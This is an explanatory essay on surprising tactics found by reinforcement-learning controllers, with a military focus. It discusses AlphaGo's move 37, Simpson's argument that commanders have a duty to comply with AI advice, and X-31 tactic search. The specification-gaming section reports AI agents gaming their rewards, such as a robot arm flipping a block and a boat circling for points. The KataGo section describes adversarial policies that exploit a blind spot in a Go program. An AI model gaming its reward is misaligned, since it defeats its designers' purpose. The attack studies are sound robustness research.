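# Unforeseen tactics in military controllers trained by reinforcement learning

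## How a goal can be predictable when the tactics are not

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and over many repetitions learns the behaviour that scores highest. Researchers have used this method to train programs for board games and video games, and military laboratories and their contractors have used it to train controllers for simulated fighters, small drones and real test aircraft. Such a controller can reach its goal very reliably using manoeuvres that nobody on the design team predicted.

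The *end* is the outcome the designers trained the controller to achieve, such as shooting down the opponent. The *means* are the manoeuvres and tactics it uses to achieve that outcome. (The law of war calls tactics "methods" and uses "means" for weapons.) *Unforeseen means* are tactics that serve the end and that the designers did not predict before training.

Unforeseen tactics are hard to reconcile with what people usually ask of military AI. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts from the widely held view that an AI system should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A controller that wins as expected, but by a manoeuvre nobody expected, does what people expect if their expectations cover only the result, but not if they also cover the tactics.

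### Training by reward

A hypothetical controller flies one of two simulated fighters in a gun fight. Ten times a second it receives an *observation*, which consists of its own speed, height and heading and the opponent's position. It responds with an *action*, which is a setting of the stick, throttle and trigger. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. When the fight ends, the simulator issues a *reward* of +1 if the opponent has gone down, −1 if the controller's own aircraft has, and 0 for a draw. The *reward function* is the formula that produces these scores, and it stands in for what the designers want.

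The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most of these algorithms share. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, applies an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. From many such cycles the algorithm adjusts the policy, so that actions which tended to precede high scores become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim as the choice of a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

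V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all the fights the policy might produce from the starting state s₀. In the hypothetical gun fight, every term except the last is zero. Suppose one policy wins by sliding in behind the opponent, as flying schools teach, and another wins equally often with a tactic no pilot has tried. Both policies have the same V, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking the familiar tactic above the new one.

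The surprises arise mainly because designers score outcomes and leave the search to find the behaviour. Some of the behaviour it finds has a purpose that becomes clear only later. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a work on agents for wargames, stresses that a good policy maximises long-term as well as short-term reward. It lists "credit assignment", the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a later score, among the difficulties of reinforcement learning. If training solves this problem, the policy may give up height or position early in a fight for a gain half a minute later, and the early loss will look like a blunder to an observer.

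*Self-play*, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself, makes the policy's tactics harder for its designers to predict. One copy exploits a weakness and the next corrects it, over perhaps millions of fights, none of which has to include a tactic that pilots are taught. Some of the resulting tactics may have no human precedent. Some may also work only against copies of the policy, which is a reason to be careful with win rates from self-play alone.

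Designers can influence how wide the search is. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to determine the best course of action. It adds that people choose to grant autonomy, which systems do not acquire just by becoming more intelligent. A team could avoid surprises by scripting every turn, but it would then get no better tactics than the ones it had already thought of.

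### Vingean uncertainty and its conditions

*Vingean uncertainty* means being confident of the result a capable agent will reach but unable to predict its individual actions. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never did. He came to think that every author who imagines an intelligence greater than their own runs into the same difficulty.

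Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose that one of its programmers could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move. That programmer could then play as well as Deep Blue by making each predicted move. To build a superhuman chess player, the programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves by intuition. They still knew that the program selected moves that led towards winning positions, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

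The rule holds only if the agent is more capable than the observer in that domain. A grandmaster may well predict a weak chess program's next move. The domain also has to be rich enough. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even flawless play at tic-tac-toe gets no better than a draw against a person who has learned the game's simple strategies, since that person makes no mistakes either. Air combat is clearly richer than tic-tac-toe, but a single phase of it, such as flying straight home at a set height, may be almost as simple.

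Confidence about the result needs its own evidence. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival, because they believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. All three beliefs have to be true, but the driver need not be very intelligent. Even a thermostat holds a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when it will next switch on.

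With a trained controller, the usual doubt is whether it has learned enough about the environment it will operate in to achieve its goal. *Strategic Maneuver and Disruption with Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2022), a review of these methods for military use, found that none of the approaches it covered guarantees performance when the test environment differs in any way from the training environment. Methods have improved since then, but a record of wins in a simulator still supports confidence only about wins in that simulator, and predicting success elsewhere requires more evidence.

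A reader commenting on the Arbital entry on Vinge's principle fairly objects that anyone with enough paper and patience could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its exact moves. The principle allows for this because it concerns prediction without a machine's help, but the objection matters for weapons. Engineers with a copy of the policy can run it through thousands of simulated fights and watch what it does, so they may discover tactics before use that nobody foresaw before training. They cannot observe how the policy would act against opponents or in settings they have not thought to simulate.

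*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can precisely and consistently predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random forecasts remain possible. The proof also doesn't apply to a dogfighting program, because it covers only systems that surpass people in general intelligence.

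Yudkowsky observes that a program less competent than humans overall can still produce strategies they did not expect, by searching a part of the space of options that they handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. The distinction matters greatly for military use, because there are good grounds to expect a surprising agent to win only if it is superior.

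### An example with invented numbers

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, can quantify how much more predictable a controller's goal is than its tactics. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a controller makes ten decisions in a fight, that each has four options, and that an observer considers the four equally likely every time. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Each decision carries two bits of uncertainty, so the whole sequence carries 20. Suppose the observer also gives the controller a 97% chance of winning. The uncertainty about the result is then

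−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97) − (0.03 × log₂ 0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits,

about a hundredth of the uncertainty about the tactics.

An observer who knows who won still knows little about how the fight went. The result provides at most 0.19 bits of information, so at least 19.8 of the 20 bits of uncertainty remain. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) calls this remainder "backward predictive uncertainty", meaning how many internal states and actions are consistent with an observed outcome. "Forward" uncertainty is how uncertain the outcome remains once the agent's state and action are known. The paper argues that intelligent action needs both to be low. By that standard, the invented controller is effective, but its actions are hard to infer from the outcome.

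Real experts would do better than guessing evenly among four options. Suppose the observer is a fighter pilot who can name one option at each decision that has a 70% chance, with 10% for each of the other three. The uncertainty falls to about 13.6 bits, but the pilot's best guess at the full sequence would still be right less than 3% of the time.

The 20 bits measure the observer's uncertainty, not randomness in the controller. If only 1,000 of the 1,048,576 sequences win, a controller that chose its options at random would win about one fight in a thousand, even though the observer's forecast of its next move would be the same as before. Arbital illustrates this with "RandomBlue", an imaginary chess player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should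 expect to lose faster, because the program has probably found something better than the best move the observer could see. But when RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, the observer should expect to win sooner.

Entropy also does not measure harm. Two equally likely sequences that end in the same victory contribute equally to it, even if one passes through an airliner's flight path.

### Malfunction, specification gaming and random variation

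Writing on autonomous weapons often groups unforeseen tactics with other kinds of unexpected behaviour. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), for instance, warns in one sentence of systems that misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and systems that escalate a conflict through unpredictable outputs. Both warnings may be sound, but the two problems have different causes and need different remedies.

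In a malfunction, a broken part, software fault or perception error makes the system fail at its task. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a military system that classifies several radiators standing close together as people because its infrared sensor picks up their heat. If the error never showed up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until the shooting was over. UNIDIR, the disarmament institute, calls such failures "known unknowns" because they are bound to occur but nobody can specify them in advance. They are as unforeseen as any novel tactic, but they work against the system's goal. The usual remedies are better sensors, more testing and backup systems.

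Specification gaming means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In a hypothetical military case, a controller rewarded for every missile it dodges might learn to prolong the fight so that the enemy fires more of them. Hardware checks would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the reward. A stronger learning algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

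Trying to keep the tactics predictable can create such loopholes. Designers often add small rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In a boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers gave the agent extra points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A team that rewards its fighter controller for pilot-like positions, to make it fly like a pilot, runs the same risk.

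Random variation is a simpler kind of unpredictability. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the available actions in each state, so the same policy can act differently in the same situation. If two drones with identical software meet the same threat, one might break left and the other right. Engineers can remove this variation by making the policy always take its most probable action. An unforeseen tactic may survive that change and appear in every fight, and it would still surprise anyone who had not seen it. Against an adaptive enemy, however, randomly mixing left and right breaks may itself be the best tactic, as mixing moves is in rock-paper-scissors.

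Unforeseen means are difficult to separate from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and AlphaGo's move 37, a famously surprising move in Go, at opposite ends of one spectrum, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The classification depends on how one states the purpose. The head-on gun attack that a program used in a 2020 simulated dogfight competition served its purpose if that was to shoot the opponent down, but begins to look like a loophole if the purpose was to do so in a manner that pilots could accept in practice combat. The term "specification gaming" would no longer identify a particular fault if "purpose" were stretched until every unwelcome tactic counted as gaming. A workable test is to take the purpose as the designers would have stated it before training and ask whether the controller achieved it.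 If it did, and people object only to how it did so, the case belongs under unforeseen means.

### Three possible verdicts

Once a case has passed that test, an unforeseen tactic may turn out to be valuable, tolerable or a hazard of its own kind.

To count as valuable, a new tactic should achieve something that familiar tactics did not. Showing this requires a comparison with a controller or pilot limited to the familiar ones. The tactic should also work against opponents that were not part of the training, and outside the simulator in which it arose. The case is stronger if people who study the tactic can explain why it works, and stronger still if they adopt it themselves.

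A tolerable tactic brings little or no advantage and may be unwelcome, but it does no serious damage because it stays within limits that hold whatever the controller does. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but still knows that it will not knock the board over. Aircraft have no such natural limits, so engineers have to set minimum heights, minimum distances and closed areas. Evidence that a tactic is tolerable would be that these limits held in every trial and that the controller performed almost as well when the designers ruled the tactic out.

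The claim that unforeseen tactics are a distinct hazard is the hardest to support. It requires evidence that the tactics caused harm while the equipment worked, the reward matched the stated purpose and chance played no part; otherwise, an existing remedy already covers the harm. The harm would typically fall on something the score leaves out, such as a friendly aircraft, a civilian or the opportunity to prevent escalation. The evidence would be especially strong if further training raised both the win rate and the harm.

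Yampolskiy argues in general terms that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe, but he does not show how often a trained system would take an unsafe one. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns of behaviour that is uncontrollable as well as unexpected. Calling behaviour uncontrollable is a stronger claim, and it requires evidence that operators tried to stop a system, or would have needed to, and could not do so in time.

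Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, calls for definitions of predictability and risk for judging whether autonomous weapons are inherently more hazardous than existing ones. Human pilots also improvise, and commanders accept this partly because they share training with the pilots and can question them afterwards. An unforeseen tactic from a machine is a new problem to the extent that it goes beyond what commanders already accept from people.

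Finally, predictability depends on who is predicting. Spazian and colleagues argue that it is neither static nor universally measurable, and attribute much of its variation to the person making the prediction and to the surroundings. An engineer who has watched a sudden turn many times in simulation may expect it, while the same turn may usefully surprise the enemy and put a wingman who wasn't told about it at risk of a collision.

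## A surprising move in Go and the military argument built on it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. One of its moves in the second game baffled nearly every expert watching. The move is probably the best-known unforeseen tactic produced by a learning program, and military writers have used it to argue about how far a commander should trust a machine's advice.

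### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On move 37 AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's white stones, on the side facing the centre. Players use this move, called a shoulder hit, to press an opponent's stone towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Conventional teaching advised against this because a player who is pressed along the fourth line gains a lot of territory between that line and the edge.

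Thomas Simpson's 2024 book chapter, *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, collects first reactions to the move from a documentary about the match. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo and was now judging the match, recalled thinking that humans never play this move because it is bad, and that nobody knows why it is bad. His remark that nobody knows why suggests that players had ruled the move out by habit and had never worked out what would follow from it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, according to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, and he lost the game.

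AlphaGo's engineers then looked up how the program had rated the move. AlphaGo includes a neural network, trained on human games, that estimates the probability that a human would choose each possible move. It gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. After the first 36 moves, about 325 points were empty, so a random choice among them would have been about thirty times as likely to produce AlphaGo's move.

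The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely a human was to play AlphaGo's move, not how good the move was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which wedged a white stone between two black ones. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) describes how AlphaGo's play then appeared to go wrong, and Lee won the game. Both AlphaGo and Lee therefore won a game with the help of a move that the network rated very unlikely for a human to play.

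Opinion of move 37 became more favourable as the second game went on. Some observers thought the position stayed balanced for a long while afterwards, but later commentators generally credited the move with winning the game. Fan Hui came to think that it had made all the earlier black stones work together, like a network. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), still presents the move in *From games to biology and beyond* as a turning point, a sign that the techniques were ready for scientific problems. He has an obvious interest in that reading, and most of the other praise came from people who already knew who had won.

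The move still does well by the standards for a valuable tactic. It worked against an opponent who had no part in the training, and an expert could explain afterwards what it had achieved. Professionals also changed how they play, although they learned from the programs' overall style rather than from this one move. According to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026), Lee told an audience in Seoul that the core concepts of Go had changed after AI. The evidence lacks a clean comparison with familiar play. The closest is the 100–0 win by AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, over the 2016 program. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, but its designers had also changed other parts of the program.

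### Why the program found it

AlphaGo's designers first trained a network to imitate human players, using about 30 million moves from their games. They then improved it through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. They used the results to train a second network that estimates the chance of winning from any position. During a match, the program combined both networks with a search that looks ahead.

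The search has to be selective. Simpson gives an average of 250 possible moves per turn in Go and games of about 150 turns, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, against about 10¹²³ for chess. Programs of AlphaGo's family choose which move to examine next with a rule of roughly this form:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability from the imitation network, N is how many times the search has examined a move from this position, n(a) is how many of those examinations were of move a, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that a human would consider, but it shrinks for each move as the search examines that move more often.

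Human habits guide where the search looks first, but it can still reach a move that a human would almost never play. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has examined moves 10,000 times. A natural-looking move with P = 0.3 that has been examined 3,000 times gets a bonus of 0.3 × 100 / 3,001, or about 0.01. An unexamined move with P = 0.0001 gets 0.0001 × 100 / 1, which is also 0.01. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search will soon try the unlikely one. If the results are good according to the estimates learned from self-play, Q(a) rises and the search keeps returning to that move.

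Simpson also points to AlphaGo's goal, since its reward depended only on whether it won, not by how much. The program would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Human players like a comfortable lead, partly because it is satisfying and partly because it usually indicates a safe win. Sometimes it doesn't, and in those positions a program that ignores the margin will make moves that look timid or pointless. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match. Shin Jin-seo, who now holds that rank, has said that AI approaches the game purely to win and that this looked very creative to him, according to *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, an April 2026 report in the Korean newspaper 아시아투데이.

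Ignoring the margin of victory does no harm in Go, but Simpson points out that the choice of what to optimise would matter far more in an open-ended setting. For example, a military planning program that maximises only the probability of taking a bridge would prefer a plan with a 90% chance of success that flattens the surrounding town to one with an 89% chance that leaves the town standing.

The blogger katbailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might not have played move 37 in the same position, because training involves several sources of randomness. An armed force that retrains a system on the same data with the same reward may therefore get different tactics, which it would have to study afresh.

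### Simpson's argument

AlphaGo entered the debate on autonomous weapons early. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Policy-Making Amid Disruptive Technological Change* (2017), a commentary from the think tank CNAS published the week countries met at the United Nations to discuss such weapons, cited AlphaGo as evidence of how fast the technology was moving. Simpson, of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, uses it in an argument that is more about headquarters staff than "killer robots". He focuses on software that recommends courses of action to a commander, who then accepts, changes or rejects them. He doesn't think a human making every decision is enough to make this arrangement uncontroversial.

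Simpson's central term is "unpredictable brilliance". Move 37 was brilliant because it proved decisive. It was unpredictable partly because a human would almost never have played it, and partly because experts who saw it didn't foresee its effect. Simpson suspects that they would have declined to play it even if a program had recommended it. This goes further than Vingean uncertainty, which concerns only the ability to predict an agent's actions, because Simpson's commander can see the plan and still cannot tell whether it is good.

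He expects the same quality wherever AI advises on tactics. Poker programs win with bets that good players consider poor, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's later chess program, will sacrifice its queen for a better position. A military adviser of this kind would often recommend roughly what the commander already had in mind, which would improve her results only modestly. The largest benefit would come from plans her staff would never have proposed, because those are the most likely to exploit the enemy's mistakes and catch the enemy unprepared. A commander who followed only the advice she already agreed with would lose most of the system's potential benefit.

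But she cannot judge those plans by the usual standards. Simpson imagines a program that recommends sending a main battle tank into a built-up area, where doctrine calls for soldiers on foot because tanks are vulnerable to infantry at close quarters. The program may have estimated that there are hardly any enemy infantry in the streets and that only a tank is fast and powerful enough to break the positions the enemy is preparing on the far side of town. But she may not be able to see those estimates. In his account, when a plan contradicts the accepted principles of military decision-making, she can judge it only by how reliable the system's recommendations have been overall.

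Simpson argues that the people who developed, tested and approved the system are mainly responsible for establishing the general record. If the commander uses the system as they directed and the plan ends badly, he holds that she is not to blame, and that any blame falls principally on the institution that authorised the system and regulates its use. He accepts that in some cases somebody may be responsible but nobody blameworthy, because the risk was proportionate. He extends the conclusion to ordinary recommendations, arguing that once a force has authorised the system, its commanders lose both the blame for bad outcomes and the credit for good ones. He expects a "post-heroic era" in which leadership survives at the lowest tactical levels but not at the operational level.

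In his view, keeping a human in the loop does not change this. He describes a ship's gun system that must engage 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She formally authorises every shot, but it would be absurd to hold her responsible for any particular one. The system fires too fast for her to make the decisions herself, and a commander who cannot evaluate a surprising plan is not making the decision either.

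### Who carries the risk

The plan with the tank is also more dangerous for its crew than the conventional plan, at least by the usual rules of thumb. Simpson generalises from this that any recommendation outside the range human commanders would choose shifts risk among the commander's own troops. Some become safer, perhaps because they are in a larger formation or have a bigger reserve behind them. Almost inevitably, others become less safe, and they may never learn of the change. The shift may be justified if it lowers the total risk or makes success more likely.

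A commander who accepts a surprising plan is choosing who will be exposed to danger, without clearly understanding why the plan was recommended. Go players don't face this problem, because a sacrificed stone has no interests. The commander can't learn much from the outcome either. Simpson notes that nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have gone, so even after a victory she can't know whether fewer people would have died under the conventional plan.

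Simpson then considers an objection from medicine. Some bioethicists want limits on diagnostic AI even where it outperforms doctors, because patients value an explanation and a share in the decision. He replies that patients may accept a worse expected outcome in order to understand their treatment, because the risk is theirs to take. Soldiers consented to risk when they enlisted, and they must follow orders afterwards. Their commander therefore isn't free to trade their safety for a plan she finds easier to explain. If a recommendation would achieve the objective better and with less risk to her troops and to civilians, and her armed force knows this, he argues that she has a duty to follow it.

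This is a moral claim, separate from a commander's legal duties, and it depends heavily on the force *knowing* that the recommendation is better. Earlier in the chapter, Simpson says no one can know in advance whether a surprising plan is objectively safer or more likely to succeed than the human alternatives. The two passages are consistent only if "knowing" means knowing from the system's record that its recommendations are better on average. The duty to comply is then as strong as the inference from that record to the plan being considered.

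### How much a general record supports

One weakness is that the record covers all of a system's recommendations, whereas the commander needs to know how reliable the surprising ones are. As an invented example, suppose that a program has made 1,000 recommendations in exercises, of which 900 were conventional and 100 were surprising. If 98% of the conventional ones were sound but only 60% of the surprising ones were, its overall record is 942 out of 1,000, or 94%. A commander who relied on that figure to judge a surprising plan would be badly overconfident. A testing organisation could separate the two groups with little effort, and Simpson's argument depends on its doing so.

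Simpson also overstates how little the commander can check. His example depends on whether there are enemy infantry in the streets, which a drone or a patrol could help to establish. Staff officers could wargame the plan or ask the program which assumption, if false, would change its advice. Fan Hui worked out what move 37 had done, but he needed time and further moves to do it. A commander may have neither, so the difficulty is real when decisions are urgent. With hours or days to plan, she can examine a recommendation that contradicts doctrine much as she would examine one from an eccentric but gifted subordinate.

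A program's overall record is also unusually informative in Go, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, there are no bystanders, and anyone can verify who won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself under the same conditions it would later compete under. A planning system for war would have to learn from exercises and simulations, with hidden information and a guessed model of the enemy. Simpson concedes much of this. He cites an AI pilot's 5–0 win in simulated dogfights, but adds that how well the simulation predicts real combat is a separate question. He also quotes the soldiers' saying that on operations "the enemy has a vote", meaning that the real enemy adapts and differs from the stand-ins a force trains against. He concludes that commanders will need to keep renewing their trust in the system throughout a campaign. The experiments on KataGo suggest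 a harsher conclusion, because they show what an adapting opponent can do even in Go.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by self-play, like AlphaGo, and enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practice and to analyze games since 2019. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, which researchers count in "visits". At 64 visits it is already better than any human.

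Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned that opponent's weaknesses rather than Go in general. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its weights. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

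The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Because this was close to a technicality, the researchers barred KataGo from passing in such positions. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

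They repeated the training against the repaired version, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the unrepaired KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

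The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so no single scale of strength can rank them all. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to beat KataGo the same way himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to win.

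KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker's win rate then fell to a few per cent or less. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker used a variation on the ring attack to recover to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against that defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from how the original network processes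 the board.

| Version attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
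| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since more visits make KataGo harder to beat and the attackers had different amounts of training. After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker. A further attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Yet no defence withstood an opponent trained specifically against it, and most of the successful attacks were versions of the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but the defended programs failed when the attack changed in ways a human would barely notice.

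They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge. If both copies evaluate a vulnerable ring of stones as safe, neither will attack it, and the mistake goes unpunished through millions of games. Self-play can therefore take a program beyond human convention and still leave it without some ordinary human knowledge.

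Programs for other games have shown similar weaknesses, though Go may be an unusual case. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, found that programs closely matched in direct play could differ by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although it ran the test only once per defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a different attack, in which an adversary removes some of a program's options at well-chosen moments, much as jamming might remove a pilot's. Self-play programs were brittle under this attack in seven game environments, and within one family of poker games, its advantage over random removal grew with the size of the game.

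### A duty to comply when the enemy has studied the system

Move 37 was a surprising tactic, but anyone who had seen AlphaGo's strength could have expected it to win. In KataGo's games against the attacker, even the winner was unpredictable. An observer relying on years of results would have given KataGo a near-certain win and been wrong nineteen times in twenty. The attacker was the one that achieved its goal by unforeseen means, because KataGo's moves lost the game.

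The flaw undermines the only kind of evidence that Simpson leaves the commander, which is a system's past record. KataGo's record was longer and more public than any military system's is likely to be, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before them. An official who had authorised KataGo because of that record would have acted reasonably. The official would have had no warning from the program's confidence either, because it stayed above 99% until the position was nearly lost.

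A human looking at the board could have helped. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack. An experienced player carrying out KataGo's moves might therefore see that the ring was about to be captured. But if the player had a duty to comply because of KataGo's general record, they would set that judgement aside and play on. Simpson treats a disagreement between machine and human as a sign that the machine's choice may be the better one. This was true at move 37, but in the ring games the human's judgement would have been better. A commander cannot tell which situation she is in merely from the fact that she disagrees with the machine.

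The comparison has limits. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they wanted against a frozen copy of their target, and an enemy headquarters will rarely have that chance. Wars also provide far fewer repetitions than Go servers. But the expert who beat KataGo by hand needed only a set of game records to learn from, and an attacker trained only on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a different superhuman program. An enemy might also capture a system, steal its software or watch it work for a few months.

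Simpson could accept all this and keep most of his position. He could reply that the people who authorise a system should hire teams to attack it the way Wang and colleagues did, and that failing to do so would be their fault and not the commander's. His account of who is responsible would then stand, but the authorisers would have to do more than he describes. The duty to comply is harder to defend. Simpson writes that once a commander has confirmed that the system suits her situation, little remains for her to do except accept its advice. But confirming this is the difficult part when an enemy is deliberately creating situations that the system misjudges, and she has to do it again each time the enemy changes tactics.

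## Learning programs used to find new tactics for human pilots and planners

Simpson's commander receives a surprising plan during operations, when she may have minutes to accept or reject it. An armed force can avoid that difficulty by using learning programs much earlier, as a source of ideas. The program searches for tactics in a simulator, specialists study what it finds, and pilots or planners adopt only what they judge sound. The designers want novelty in this case, and a bad idea does little harm if somebody recognises it in time.

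### The X-31 and its learning program

The X-31 was an experimental jet that American and German engineers built around 1990 to manoeuvre beyond the stall. A wing's lift increases with its angle to the oncoming air, the *angle of attack*, until the wing stalls. The airflow then separates from the wing, lift falls and the control surfaces lose much of their effect. Paddles in the X-31's engine exhaust deflected the thrust, so its pilot could still point the nose after an ordinary fighter would have stopped responding to the controls.

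This ability made unusual manoeuvres possible, such as the Herbst reversal, in which the aircraft pitches up past the stall, swings its nose round at low speed and flies off roughly the way it came, using much less space than an ordinary turn. Pilots who can fly such manoeuvres still need to know when they win fights. Carter (2005), in *Time-Optimization of High Performance Combat Maneuvers*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, still found that engineers had done little to optimise a wide range of combat manoeuvres for aircraft of this kind.

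*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a project that used a computer to search for new tactics in simulated one-against-one air combat. The program was a *learning classifier system*, a collection of if-then rules that compete to control the aircraft, so its policy is a list of rules rather than a neural network.

In an invented example of a classifier system, the simulator describes the situation at each step as six binary digits. The first two give the distance to the opponent, the next two its direction and the last two the difference in height. Every rule has a condition in the same format, in which the symbol # stands for either digit, so the rule "01##10: turn hard left" applies in four situations. Several rules usually match at once, and the system chooses between their actions by a vote weighted by each rule's *strength*, a number that estimates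 how well fights go when the system follows that rule. After the fight, the system uses the score to adjust the strengths of the rules it followed.

A genetic algorithm then creates new rules from the strong ones. It cuts two parent rules at the same place and exchanges the ends, a step called crossover. If the parents are 01##10 and 1#0011 and the cut comes after the third symbol, the offspring are 01#011 and 1#0#10. Occasionally the algorithm also changes a symbol at random, which is called mutation. The offspring replace weak rules and are tested in the next round of fights. An unfamiliar rule is as likely to survive as a familiar one with the same score.

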